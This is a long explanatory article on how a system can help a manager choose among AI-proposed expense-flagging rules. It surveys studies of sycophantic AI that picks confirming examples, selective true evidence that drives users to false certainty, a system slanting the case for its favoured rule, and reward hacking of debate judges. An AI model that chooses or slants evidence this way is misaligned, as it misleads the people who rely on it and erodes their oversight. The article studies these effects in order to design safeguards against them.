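So a manager is more likely to find R1's mistakes by checking the claims it flags than the ones it doesn't, although five checks will usually find none. If the rule is "no receipt and over $500", she could check all 95 claims it flags and agree every time.

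### When an AI chooses the examples

Wason's participants chose their own tests, but in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 choose the number sequences. They wanted to know how sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with users, affects what people learn. Their 557 participants first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. They then saw two more sequences, and guessed and rated again after each. The true rule this time was that all three numbers are even.

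The researchers gave the AI different instructions in five groups. In the confirming group, it chose sequences that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2". In the disconfirming group, it chose sequences that fitted the true rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14. In the random group, it ignored the guess and took sequences from a list of random even numbers. The default group had the ordinary model, with no instructions about which sequences to choose. In the fifth group, the AI had instructions to praise the participant's thinking, and 11.8% of people found the rule. The results for the other four were:

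| Sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default model | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The 23.6-point gap in discovery between the random and default groups is far too large to be due to chance, though the comparison was exploratory. Batista and Griffiths's planned comparison, between confirming and disconfirming sequences, came out in the predicted direction but wasn't statistically significant (p = .143). The default group did worse than the disconfirming group, but the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = .043).

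Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the default model was equivalent to one instructed to confirm. For discovery, they counted any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That standard is loose, because only 5.9% of the default group found the rule and even the disconfirming group's rate was only 8.2 points higher.

The evidence on confidence is stronger. The difference in confidence between the confirming and disconfirming groups was highly significant, and it remained among people who never found the rule. Among these people, confidence rose by 10.5 points for those shown confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 points for those shown disconfirming ones.

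Uneven drop-out makes the results harder to interpret. In the random group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the most confused people left, the results from those who stayed would make random sequences look better than they were. Drop-out is unlikely to explain the whole gap in discovery rates, though. Even if a quarter of the random group had left without a final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's rate would still be about 22%.

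About 70% of the people who saw random sequences and gave a final guess also failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points. Their average confidence must therefore have been about 57 or higher when they had seen only 2-4-6. If a system can ask another question, a manager who knows she is unsure is far more useful to it than one who is confident in a wrong answer.

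Random sequences may have worked better than disconfirming ones because they ruled out more guesses at once. The sequence 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still rises in equal steps, so a participant could switch to "even numbers in equal steps". Three different even numbers in random order rise only one time in six, so most such sequences rule out any guess that requires the numbers to rise.

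The experiment is direct evidence that the choice of true examples affects which general rule people adopt. It applies to the manager's shortlist only by analogy, because participants came up with the candidate rules themselves and were trying to find somebody else's rule.

### Why agreeable examples make people surer

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that the same thing would happen to a person who reasoned perfectly. Such a person has seen some data d₀ and believes each possible rule h with probability p(h | d₀). She tells the AI one rule, h\*, which she picks at random in proportion to her beliefs. The AI replies with an example d₁ that it draws from the cases covered by h\*. She assumes that the example came from the true rule and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

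p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum runs over every rule h′ that she considers possible. To find her average belief after the example, one multiplies this expression by the chance that she sees d₁, and adds up the results for all possible examples. That chance depends on which rule she told the AI:

Σ p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀)

This sum is the same as the one in the denominator, so the two cancel, leaving p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) summed over all examples. The probabilities of the examples under any one rule add up to 1, so the total is p(h | d₀), which is what she believed before. On average, then, the conversation doesn't change her belief.

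Each person nevertheless becomes more confident. Suppose that 200 people think "even numbers rising by 2" and "even numbers" are equally likely, and that the second rule is true. Suppose also, for simplicity, that one in ten sequences of even numbers rises by 2. Half of the people name the wrong rule, and the AI shows them a sequence that rises by 2. Such a sequence is ten times as likely under the wrong rule as under the true one, so their belief in the wrong rule goes from 50% to 91%. Of the 100 who name the true rule, 90 see a sequence that doesn't rise by 2 and reject the wrong rule. The other 10 see one that does and also become 91% sure of the wrong rule.

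| | People who favour the wrong rule | People certain of the true rule | Average belief in the wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example from the person's guess | 110, each 91% sure | 90 | 50% |
| Two examples from the person's guess | 101, each 99% sure | 99 | 50% |
| One example from the true rule | 20, each 91% sure | 180 | 9% |
| Two examples from the true rule | 2, each 99% sure | 198 | 1% |

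Every example in the table consists of even numbers, so the AI never shows anything that breaks the true rule. (In the general proof, the AI may also show examples that break it. The experiment did not allow that.)

The logarithm of a person's belief in a rule h is, apart from a constant, the logarithm of her starting belief plus log p(d | h) for each example d. If the examples come from the true rule, the average of log p(d | h) approaches a fixed value as they accumulate, and this value is highest for the rule whose predictions are closest to the truth. Her belief therefore converges on the true rule if it is among those she considers, and otherwise on the nearest alternative. Even perfectly chosen examples can't lead her to R2 if the shortlist leaves it out.

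The person becomes falsely confident because she assumes the sample is unbiased. If she knew that the AI always matched her guess, she would expect a sequence rising by 2 after guessing that rule, whichever rule was true. The likelihood ratio would be 1, as with the Sunday claim, so she would stay at 50%.

### When the AI proposes the rule

The cancellation happens only because people pick h\* according to their own beliefs. Batista and Griffiths don't consider an AI that picks it for them, but the effect can be calculated from the same numbers. If the AI proposes "even numbers rising by 2" to all 200 people and takes its examples from that rule, everyone sees a sequence rising by 2. Average belief in the wrong rule then rises from 50% to 91% after one example and to 99% after two. The biased examples move everyone towards the AI's choice, instead of strengthening what each person already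 believed as they do when people propose the rules.

This applies best to a manager who is still working out what she meant by her rule and takes the system's examples as typical of it. If she already knows which claims she would flag, she learns nothing new about the rule from seeing another $900 claim without a receipt.

People may also be better at testing rules that they didn't write. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) compared students who only assessed hypotheses in the 2-4-6 task with students who also had to generate them. Those who only assessed hypotheses consistently tried to disprove them, while those who also generated them used a different strategy. This result is encouraging for a manager with a shortlist, but participants in the capture-the-flag experiment showed affirmation bias even though they too were judging specifications that somebody else had written.

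### Striking examples

Systems often illustrate a rule with its clearest examples, such as the largest claims for R1. Researchers have long used a similar method to find out what a single neuron, one small unit of a neural network, responds to. They run many sentences through the network, pick the ones that activate the neuron most and look for what those sentences have in common.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how examples from a single collection of text can mislead people studying BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia-based questions and answers, those that most strongly activated the same neuron described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described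 people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections would have formed a confident but incomplete account of the neuron.

Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Across four collections of text, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets chosen using a random combination of neurons, so a clear pattern was not evidence that the researchers had picked out a meaningful part of the network.

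According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, each collection covers a narrow range of language and BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at any extreme tend to resemble one another. They add that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set and another only 0.56.

The same could happen with expenses. If the ten largest claims of the year all came from one trade fair, a manager shown them as examples of R1 might conclude that the rule was about trade fairs. Another year's claims might suggest it was about flights. The analogy is imperfect because the manager can also read the rule, whereas the BERT annotators were looking for a pattern in the examples.

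Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several collections of text, and later researchers have adopted versions of this advice. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checked that each set of examples came from at least two sources, but noted that the illusion could still occur. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range of activation, to include weak examples as well as strong ones. It then tested the resulting descriptions on separate articles. The tests included near misses, in which a similar feature was active but the described one wasn't.

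An expense system could do the same by illustrating R1 with claims of $510 and $700 as well as $4,000, and with a $490 claim that R1 passes. The manager would then have a more accurate picture of R1, but she still might not be able to tell whether she meant R2, because all four claims might lack receipts.

### Typical and atypical cases

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, proposed showing both prototypes, which are typical cases that together resemble the whole collection, and criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. The method finds criticisms by calculating each case's average similarity to the whole collection, subtracting its average similarity to the prototypes, and looking for the largest differences in either direction. It also favours criticisms that differ from one another.

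For example, suppose that of 100 claims, 60 are for hotels, 30 for meals and 10 for mileage. The prototypes are two hotel claims and one meal claim. Two claims have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same type and 0 otherwise.

| Type of claim | Similarity to all claims | Similarity to the prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Meal | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
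| Mileage | 0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

The method would choose a mileage claim as the first criticism. That would help a manager whose real rule was "no receipt, unless the claim is for mileage", because she might look at many typical claims without remembering the exception.

The evidence that criticisms help people is thin. In the paper's pilot study (reproduced in slides by Jitkrittum, 2017), four people sorted animal pictures into groups such as red foxes and kit foxes. They were right 87.5% of the time after seeing prototypes and criticisms, 75% after prototypes alone, 55% after the same number of random pictures and 56% after all the pictures. Criticisms also slowed them from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes per question. With four participants whose scores varied widely, the difference between 87.5% and 75% could easily be due to chance. A reviewer for the NIPS conference (2016) added that randomly chosen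 criticisms might have worked as well, which the study didn't test.

*SAMOSA* (2025), which describes a way of choosing cases for people to label, suggests that atypical cases might help people label more accurately, but leaves this to future research. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites a 2004 finding that examples near the boundary between two classes often give more insight than those closest to the case in question.

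*Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) argues for prototypes on the grounds that people naturally classify things by comparing them with a typical case. This tendency may make prototypes easy to understand, but it is also a reason for caution. A typical claim over $500 has no receipt, so it looks just like the claims a manager who meant R2 has in mind.

### Safeguards for choosing examples

The system can avoid favouring a rule by choosing examples without regard to any candidate rule, as in Batista and Griffiths' random group. It would pick at random from the past claims the manager hasn't marked, then show how each rule treats them.

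Independent sampling removes the bias but may reveal very little. R1 and R2 disagree on only 10 of the 1,000 past claims, so five random claims have about a 5% chance of including one of the 10. The manager would have to look at about 260 claims to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Five claims drawn from those that R1 flags would have a 23% chance of exposing R1. Random sequences worked well in the number task because most sequences of even numbers contradict a guess like "increases by 2".

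A compromise is to show one randomly chosen claim of each of the eight kinds. R1 and R2 disagree on four of the kinds, so the difference will appear, and the system hasn't picked claims to suit either rule. But the manager then sees rare kinds as often as common ones, and somebody still has to decide which features define the kinds. If those features left out receipts, the display could again hide the difference between R1 and R2. The system could also look for claims on which the rules disagree, which is quicker, but then the choice of claims depends on the rules.

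Telling the manager how the system picked its examples should help in principle, because the false confidence in the derivation came from a wrong belief about the sampling. But a vague warning may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who discusses a yes-or-no question with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In one version, the chatbot has two true pieces of evidence in each round and may mention only one. In some rounds it picks the one that better supports the opinion the user just expressed, and in the rest it picks at random.

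Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each setting and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. For a user who suspected nothing, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when the chatbot selected its evidence in only 10% of rounds. A user who knew about the selection, but had to work out how frequent it was, did better, but still became this sure of the false answer significantly more often once selection reached 20% of rounds. True but selected evidence misled this user more than invented evidence did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

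These results come from simulations of long conversations, not from real people looking at a single screen of examples. They suggest that "these examples may be selective" is a weak safeguard, because the manager still has to guess how selective they are. She would know exactly what the examples can show if the label read "These are five claims drawn at random from the 100 that this rule flags." Real people might not make the right correction, however. The law students in the bail study had read a warning about what the descriptions meant, and many still trusted a model that used race and gender.

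The manager could also ask for cases herself. That would take some control away from the system, but the positive test strategy suggests that she would mostly ask for claims that a rule flags, and so would not notice when a rule is too narrow. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 version of the 2-4-6 task in which Tweney and colleagues greatly improved success by calling sequences that fitted the rule DAX and all others MED, instead of answering yes or no. People treated these as two rules and tested each with examples they expected to fit, so they also tested sequences they expected to break the original rule. An expense system could similarly label its verdicts "hold" and "pay", describe when it does each, and offer examples of both.

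She shouldn't simply ask an AI to choose the tests for her. Jhaveri and colleagues gave a version of Wason's task to language models in eleven set-ups, testing some models both with and without a mode that makes them reason before answering. The models also tended to test sequences that fitted their own guesses. Instructions to try opposites or to look for two rules raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% in the set-ups with reasoning, but asking for two rules made several of those without reasoning do worse. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may test their guesses better.

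Even when the manager decides what kind of claim to see, the system picks the specific claim. If she asks for one that R1 passes, the system could show her a $40 lunch from a Tuesday with a receipt, which R2 and R3 also pass. The system should draw at random from all the claims that meet her request, and let her ask for a narrower kind, such as small claims without receipts.

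## Showing evidence for and against each rule

The expense system can recommend R1 and explain why, or it can recommend nothing and give the manager evidence for and against each rule on the shortlist. Supporters of giving only evidence hope that people will weigh the rules themselves if they have no recommendation to accept. Experiments have compared the two approaches on house prices, incomes and word puzzles. Participants did not choose a general rule in any of them, so the results apply to the manager only by analogy.

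### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always says what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives points for and against it, but never says what to do. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, yet most AI advisers work like Bluster.

Miller calls the alternative "evaluative AI". The system may narrow the options to a few likely ones, but it doesn't single one out. The person picks an option to examine, sees the evidence for and against it, and moves on to another when she likes. In Miller's example, a program for diagnosing skin cancer highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma learns that the location, colour, scarring and bleeding support it, while the asymmetric shape, itching and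 recent change of colour count against it.

Miller blames much overreliance on fixation, in which people look for support for one hypothesis and neglect the others. A recommendation encourages fixation, and explaining the recommendation often makes the fixation worse. Even an answer to "why R1 and not R2?" supports R1, without giving the case for R2 or comparing R2 with R3.

A manager can still have a favourite, however. Miller cites a 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it.

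Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, which describes the choice of a rule quite well. But Miller admits that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes effort. Being able to choose which hypotheses to explore also helps the manager less if the right one is missing and they can't add it.

### Weight of evidence

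Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, put the proposal into practice with a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is

woe(h | e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The fraction is the likelihood ratio between h and its rivals. A positive weight supports h, a negative weight counts against it, and zero does neither.

Suppose the manager typed "Where's the paperwork?" beside a claim she flagged. In the company's records, 60% of managers who meant R2 left a comment like this, compared with 5% of those who meant R1 and 15% of those who meant R3. If the three rules were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the comment when R2 is false is the average of 5% and 15%, or 10%. The weight of evidence for R2 is ln(0.60 / 0.10), or about 1.8.

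| Rule | Chance of the comment if the rule is right | Chance if it is wrong | Weight of evidence | Chance the rule is right, given the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 "over $500" | 5% | 37.5% | −2.0 | 6% |
| R2 "no receipt" | 60% | 10% | +1.8 | 75% |
| R3 "filed at a weekend" | 15% | 32.5% | −0.8 | 19% |

The system can add the weights of several pieces of evidence, as long as the pieces are independent. If it counted the same comment twice, once as "mentions paperwork" and once as "asks a question about documents", R2 would look about 95% likely instead of 75%. Le and colleagues also suggest that people multiply each weight by how much they think that evidence matters. A manager who had typed the comment as a joke could set its weight to zero.

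The claims she has marked fit all three rules, so they have a weight of 0 when the three are compared with each other. But the system could make the same claims look like support for each rule by comparing it with a larger set of rules. Eight kinds of claim allow 2⁸ = 256 rules, and 64 of those fit her examples. R1 predicts her verdicts with certainty, but only 63 of the other 255 rules do, so R1 gets a weight of log(255 / 63), or about 1.4. R2 and R3 get the same weight, so a screen that showed only R1's score would be accurate but misleading.

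### A trial with house prices

Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, given six features such as its age and location. The researchers chose the houses so that a model predicted the wrong price for half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw only that evidence, so they didn't know which price it supported. The third saw the evidence on all three prices but no prediction.

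| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth, and lower is better. People who saw evidence on all three prices scored significantly better than both other groups. The differences in time could easily be due to chance. People who saw the evidence were also better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They agreed with right predictions 22 percentage points more often than with wrong ones, compared with 8 points for people who saw a recommendation.

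The advantage of showing evidence depends on how often the model is right. Showing people evidence on all three prices instead of a recommendation reduced their agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 points and with right ones by 6.6 points. If everyone whom the evidence led to reject a wrong price had picked the right one, the evidence would have produced more right answers whenever the model was right less than 76% of the time. But they had two other prices to choose from, and if only half of them had picked the right one, that threshold would be 61%. A test in which the model is wrong about half of the houses therefore favours showing evidence.

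Evidence can also mislead people even when they see no recommendation. Le and colleagues report a follow-up in which 95 participants explained their answers. For one house, the evidence pointed clearly to a medium price and everyone chose medium, although the true price was high.

### A trial with evidence on request

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) came closer to Miller's proposal by letting people decide when to look at the evidence. In this preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany saw 20 characteristics of each of four individuals and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. The researcher drew the four from a set of 20 cases, and the AI was right in 15 of the 20.

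| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz had predicted that people would make the best estimates if they had to ask for the evidence. The group that had to ask had the worst average score, though the differences between the five groups could easily be due to chance. Of the 91 people in that group, 57 opened the evidence both for and against every time.

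Unopened evidence explains only part of the difference from the house-price trial, because people who always saw the evidence didn't clearly benefit either. It may matter more that this task had only two answers. Evidence that someone earns more than the median is also evidence against their earning less, so a list of points for and against one answer covers the other too. With three house prices or three rules, a list for one doesn't cover the others. The recommendation in this task was also a probability, such as 62%, which showed people how unsure the AI was, whereas Le and colleagues' recommendation was only a price.

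The AI was also right more often, so there was less overreliance to prevent. With four estimates per person, the scores were noisy. The margin of error on the difference between the last two groups in the table is nearly 0.04, so the experiment could have missed a benefit like the 0.02 that Le and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, but based on them, a company has more reason to show evidence on every rule by default than to hide it behind buttons.

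### Newer trials

People opened evidence about as often in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and its certainty. They could open two documents that the verdict was based on, and then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The documents opened on the same screen. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time.

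Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. They distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones well, but the experiment doesn't show that the documents caused this, because every group could open them. Everyone also saw a recommendation, so the experiment didn't test Miller's proposal. It does show that people can rely on an explanation instead of checking the documents. Among people without a written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one.

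Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants trusted a document more because it contained statistics. An expense system could exploit this by attaching a figure to R1, such as "covers 71% of spending", that is irrelevant to what the manager meant.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested whether recommendations change how much evidence people demand. Their 290 participants looked at 16 words and judged whether a particular theme connected some of them, helped by an AI that was right 70% of the time. This task is a little closer to the manager's, because a theme is a general description that may or may not fit the examples, and the puzzles contained misleading words.

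The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how well they told real themes from false ones. But people who saw recommendations said yes on less evidence. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion, which uses the same z as d-prime:

c = −½ [z(real themes accepted) + z(false themes accepted)]

A higher c means that people demand more evidence before saying yes. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19 and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When people could explore other interpretations alongside a recommendation, c was still 0.21 lower. Evidence without a recommendation lowered it by only 0.09, which could be due to chance. People who knew more about the task were better at spotting themes, but their knowledge had no effect on c.

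The difference between 0.09 and 0.19 is small, and people without AI were so reluctant to say yes that a lower threshold for doing so wasn't obviously bad for them. Still, the result is a reason not to mark R1 as "recommended" on a screen that otherwise treats the rules equally. Miller helped run both this trial and the house-price trial, so independent replications would be valuable.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

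Another way to prevent fixation is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in a 2021 experiment, along with delaying the AI's answer and showing it only on request. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing. According to Miller, they reduced overreliance only slightly and didn't significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked the more effective designs least.

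Answering first can also make people too attached to their own answers. Le and colleagues describe studies in which radiologists who had already read an X-ray were less likely to use an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

A manager who already knows her rule has less to lose than a radiologist. But if she has no clear rule and hurriedly writes "the big ones", she may defend R1 just because she wrote it. The system could reduce this risk by asking her to name a claim that would prove her rule wrong, as the best anaesthetists did when they looked for evidence against their first diagnosis.

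### Contrasting explanations and second opinions

A system can also argue for more than one answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness—Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si and colleagues (2023) had people check factual claims using a language model's explanations. People relied too much on wrong explanations, but less so when the model explained both why the claim might be true and why it might be false. Even then, they did not do significantly better than people who used search results. Explaining two answers also did not raise overall accuracy in the earlier experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

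A dissenting explanation gives the case against a model's prediction, drawn from a different model that disagrees. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, build on the fact that models with similar accuracy can give different answers in particular cases. In their pilot study, showing people dissenting explanations reduced overreliance without reducing overall accuracy. On the manager's shortlist, the rival rules already supply a dissenting view, so the system doesn't have to invent one.

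Second opinions can make people too sceptical of an AI's recommendations. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) found that always showing a second opinion alongside the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whether the opinion came from a person or another AI. Letting people ask for a second opinion avoided the increase in underreliance in some cases.

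### Debate between two advisers

In a debate, two AI advisers argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), short debates in 2022 didn't help judges answer questions about a text. But a year later, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

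Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged claims about the disease before and after either a debate or a conversation with a single adviser that argued for an assigned answer. The debaters and the single adviser were versions of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and participants could question them. Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

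The single adviser did badly because it was wrong about half the time. When a wrong adviser contradicted judges who had started out right, 51% of them gave up the right answer. Across all sessions, judges ended up right about 84% of the time with a right adviser and 37% with a wrong one. If judges responded the same way to a better adviser, they would do as well with one that was right 70% of the time as they did with the debate, and better with a more accurate one. An expense system that has no grounds for preferring one of three rules is right much less than 70% of the time.

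Carro and colleagues tested debate on less familiar topics, such as whether there are safety concerns about "mirror life", with 507 people across five set-ups. Each debate judge read and judged only one finished debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because the debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The two trials still point the same way, on different topics and with different models.

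Having several judges vote on the answer after the debate worked even better, raising accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A company that wants one rule for all its managers could therefore have them read the same arguments and vote separately.

The debaters in these experiments had facts that the judges lacked. In the expense example, only the manager knows what she meant, but the advisers can still tell her what each rule would do. For example, R1 would allow a $40 taxi fare without a receipt.

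### When one system writes both sides

A two-column layout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. A system that favours R1 could cite the company's spending figures for R1, offer only "receipts are often useful" for R2, and warn that R2 would flag a lost bus ticket. All of this might be true, but the effect would be close to explaining only R1, the wrong rule. Weight-of-evidence scores are harder to slant because they come from a formula, but the system still decides which facts to score.

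The imbalance may be unintentional. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. A system that rates R1 as the most likely rule may therefore write a better case for it even when told to be fair.

Giving each rule its own advocate helps counter deliberate omissions, because an advocate whose only task is to win support for R2 has every reason to find the taxi fare that R1's advocate would leave out. Separate advocates help much less if they make the same mistakes. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues each used two copies of one model as advocates. If both copies treat a card statement as a receipt, neither will point out to the manager that R2 would pass claims with only a card statement. Models from different companies would help if their assumptions differ. In a related test by Carro and colleagues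 with AI models as judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% on seven-judge panels that mixed different models, but lowered it from 51% to 48% on panels of seven copies of one model.

Advocates may also differ in skill. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested a proposer and a critic on code and logic problems. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and when the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. If the same holds for people, a company could save the manager time by replacing a long debate with one critique of each rule from a different model.

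Debate isn't always the best way to use two advisers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement together. This worked better than debate for the weakest AI judges, by 6.3% on average, but slightly worse for stronger judges. The danger with a shortlist is that two advisers who agreed on R1 would again be giving the manager a recommendation, which would now seem to have two supporters.

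Some correct rules are harder to defend because they need more explanation. An advocate for "no receipt, unless the claim is for mileage" has to justify the exception as well as the basic rule "no receipt". If each advocate gets 100 words, the one defending the longer rule has less room to make the case. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a similar problem in training AI models through debate. Limits of up to 150 words stopped critics from exploiting the judge through length, but also kept them from fully explaining subtle errors.

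Listing several versions of one idea can bias a debate as well as a shortlist, because each version gets its own advocate. Giving each group of related rules a single advocate would prevent this, and if the manager chose a group, its advocate could explain how the rules differ.

### Time, effort and underreliance

Evidence usually takes longer to read than a recommendation. In the word puzzles, people spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision when they had evidence and no recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation. The difference was 10 to 15 seconds in the income experiment, and there was no difference for house prices. Debates take far longer, with sessions of about 11 minutes each in Rahman and colleagues' study.

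Even 11 minutes may be worthwhile, because the manager chooses the rule only once. R1 and R2 disagree on 10 of the company's 1,000 past claims. If each wrong verdict takes 15 minutes to correct, adopting R1 adds 150 minutes of work per 1,000 claims. The debate then saves as much time as it takes if it raises her chance of choosing correctly by about 7 percentage points, which is almost exactly the gain Rahman and colleagues measured. Over 10,000 claims, a gain of less than one point would be enough.

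Underreliance also matters less here than in most of these experiments, because rejecting a correct rule only leads to another question for the manager. Suppose again that adopting a wrong rule is five times as bad as rejecting a correct one, and that evidence affects managers as it did Le and colleagues' participants, who accepted wrong proposals 20.6 points less often and correct ones 6.6 points less often. Showing evidence would then be better than recommending a rule unless more than about 94% of the system's recommendations were correct.

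## Testing the chosen rule on cases

After the manager has weighed the evidence and picked a rule, she has approved only a description. The system will apply the rule to claims she has never seen, and R1 won't flag a taxi fare that lacks a receipt, however well the rule is worded. She can check her choice by judging some claims herself and comparing her decisions with the rule's results.

Studies of programmers using AI are closer to the manager's situation than most research on AI advice, because AI systems often offer programmers several programs for one request, and a program is a general rule. But in most of these experiments the researchers told participants what the program should do, while the manager has her own rule in mind.

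### Separating cases

Two claims are enough to tell R1 "over $500", R2 "no receipt" and R3 "filed at a weekend" apart:

| Claim | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: $800, with receipt, weekend | flag | pass | flag |
| Case B: $800, with receipt, weekday | flag | pass | pass |

The system finds such claims by running every candidate rule on a large set of claims and keeping those on which the verdicts differ. It shows the manager a few without revealing which rule gives which verdict, and asks whether she would flag each one. It then compares her answers with each rule's verdicts. Her answers match R1 if she flags both claims, R2 if she passes both, and R3 if she flags only A.

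Hiding the rules matters because she may already prefer one. If the screen showed that R1 would flag case A, she might agree because of what she had read about R1.

If she flags B but not A, her answers match no candidate, so either she made a mistake or her rule isn't on the shortlist. For example, she might accept large weekend claims with receipts because she expects them from staff who travel then, but find similar claims odd on a weekday.

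A match doesn't prove that a candidate is right, either. Each of the four possible pairs of answers fits 16 of the 64 rules. A manager who meant "over $500 or no receipt" would flag both claims, as R1 does, and one who meant "over $500 and no receipt" would pass both, as R2 does. A third case, the $40 Tuesday taxi fare without a receipt, would expose both mismatches, because the first manager would flag it while R1 passes it, and the second would pass it while R2 flags it.

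### When an answer may be wrong

Suppose the three candidates are equally likely at first, and the manager gives the wrong verdict on 10% of claims, independently each time. Bayes' rule then gives these chances:

| Her answers | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes A and B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| Passes A and B, then passes another pair like them | under 1% | 99% | 1% |
| Flags B but not A | 47% | 47% | 5% |

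The second pair should be different claims of the same kinds, since she may remember what she said about the first. Repetition won't correct a mistake she makes every time, such as overlooking the icon that marks a receipt.

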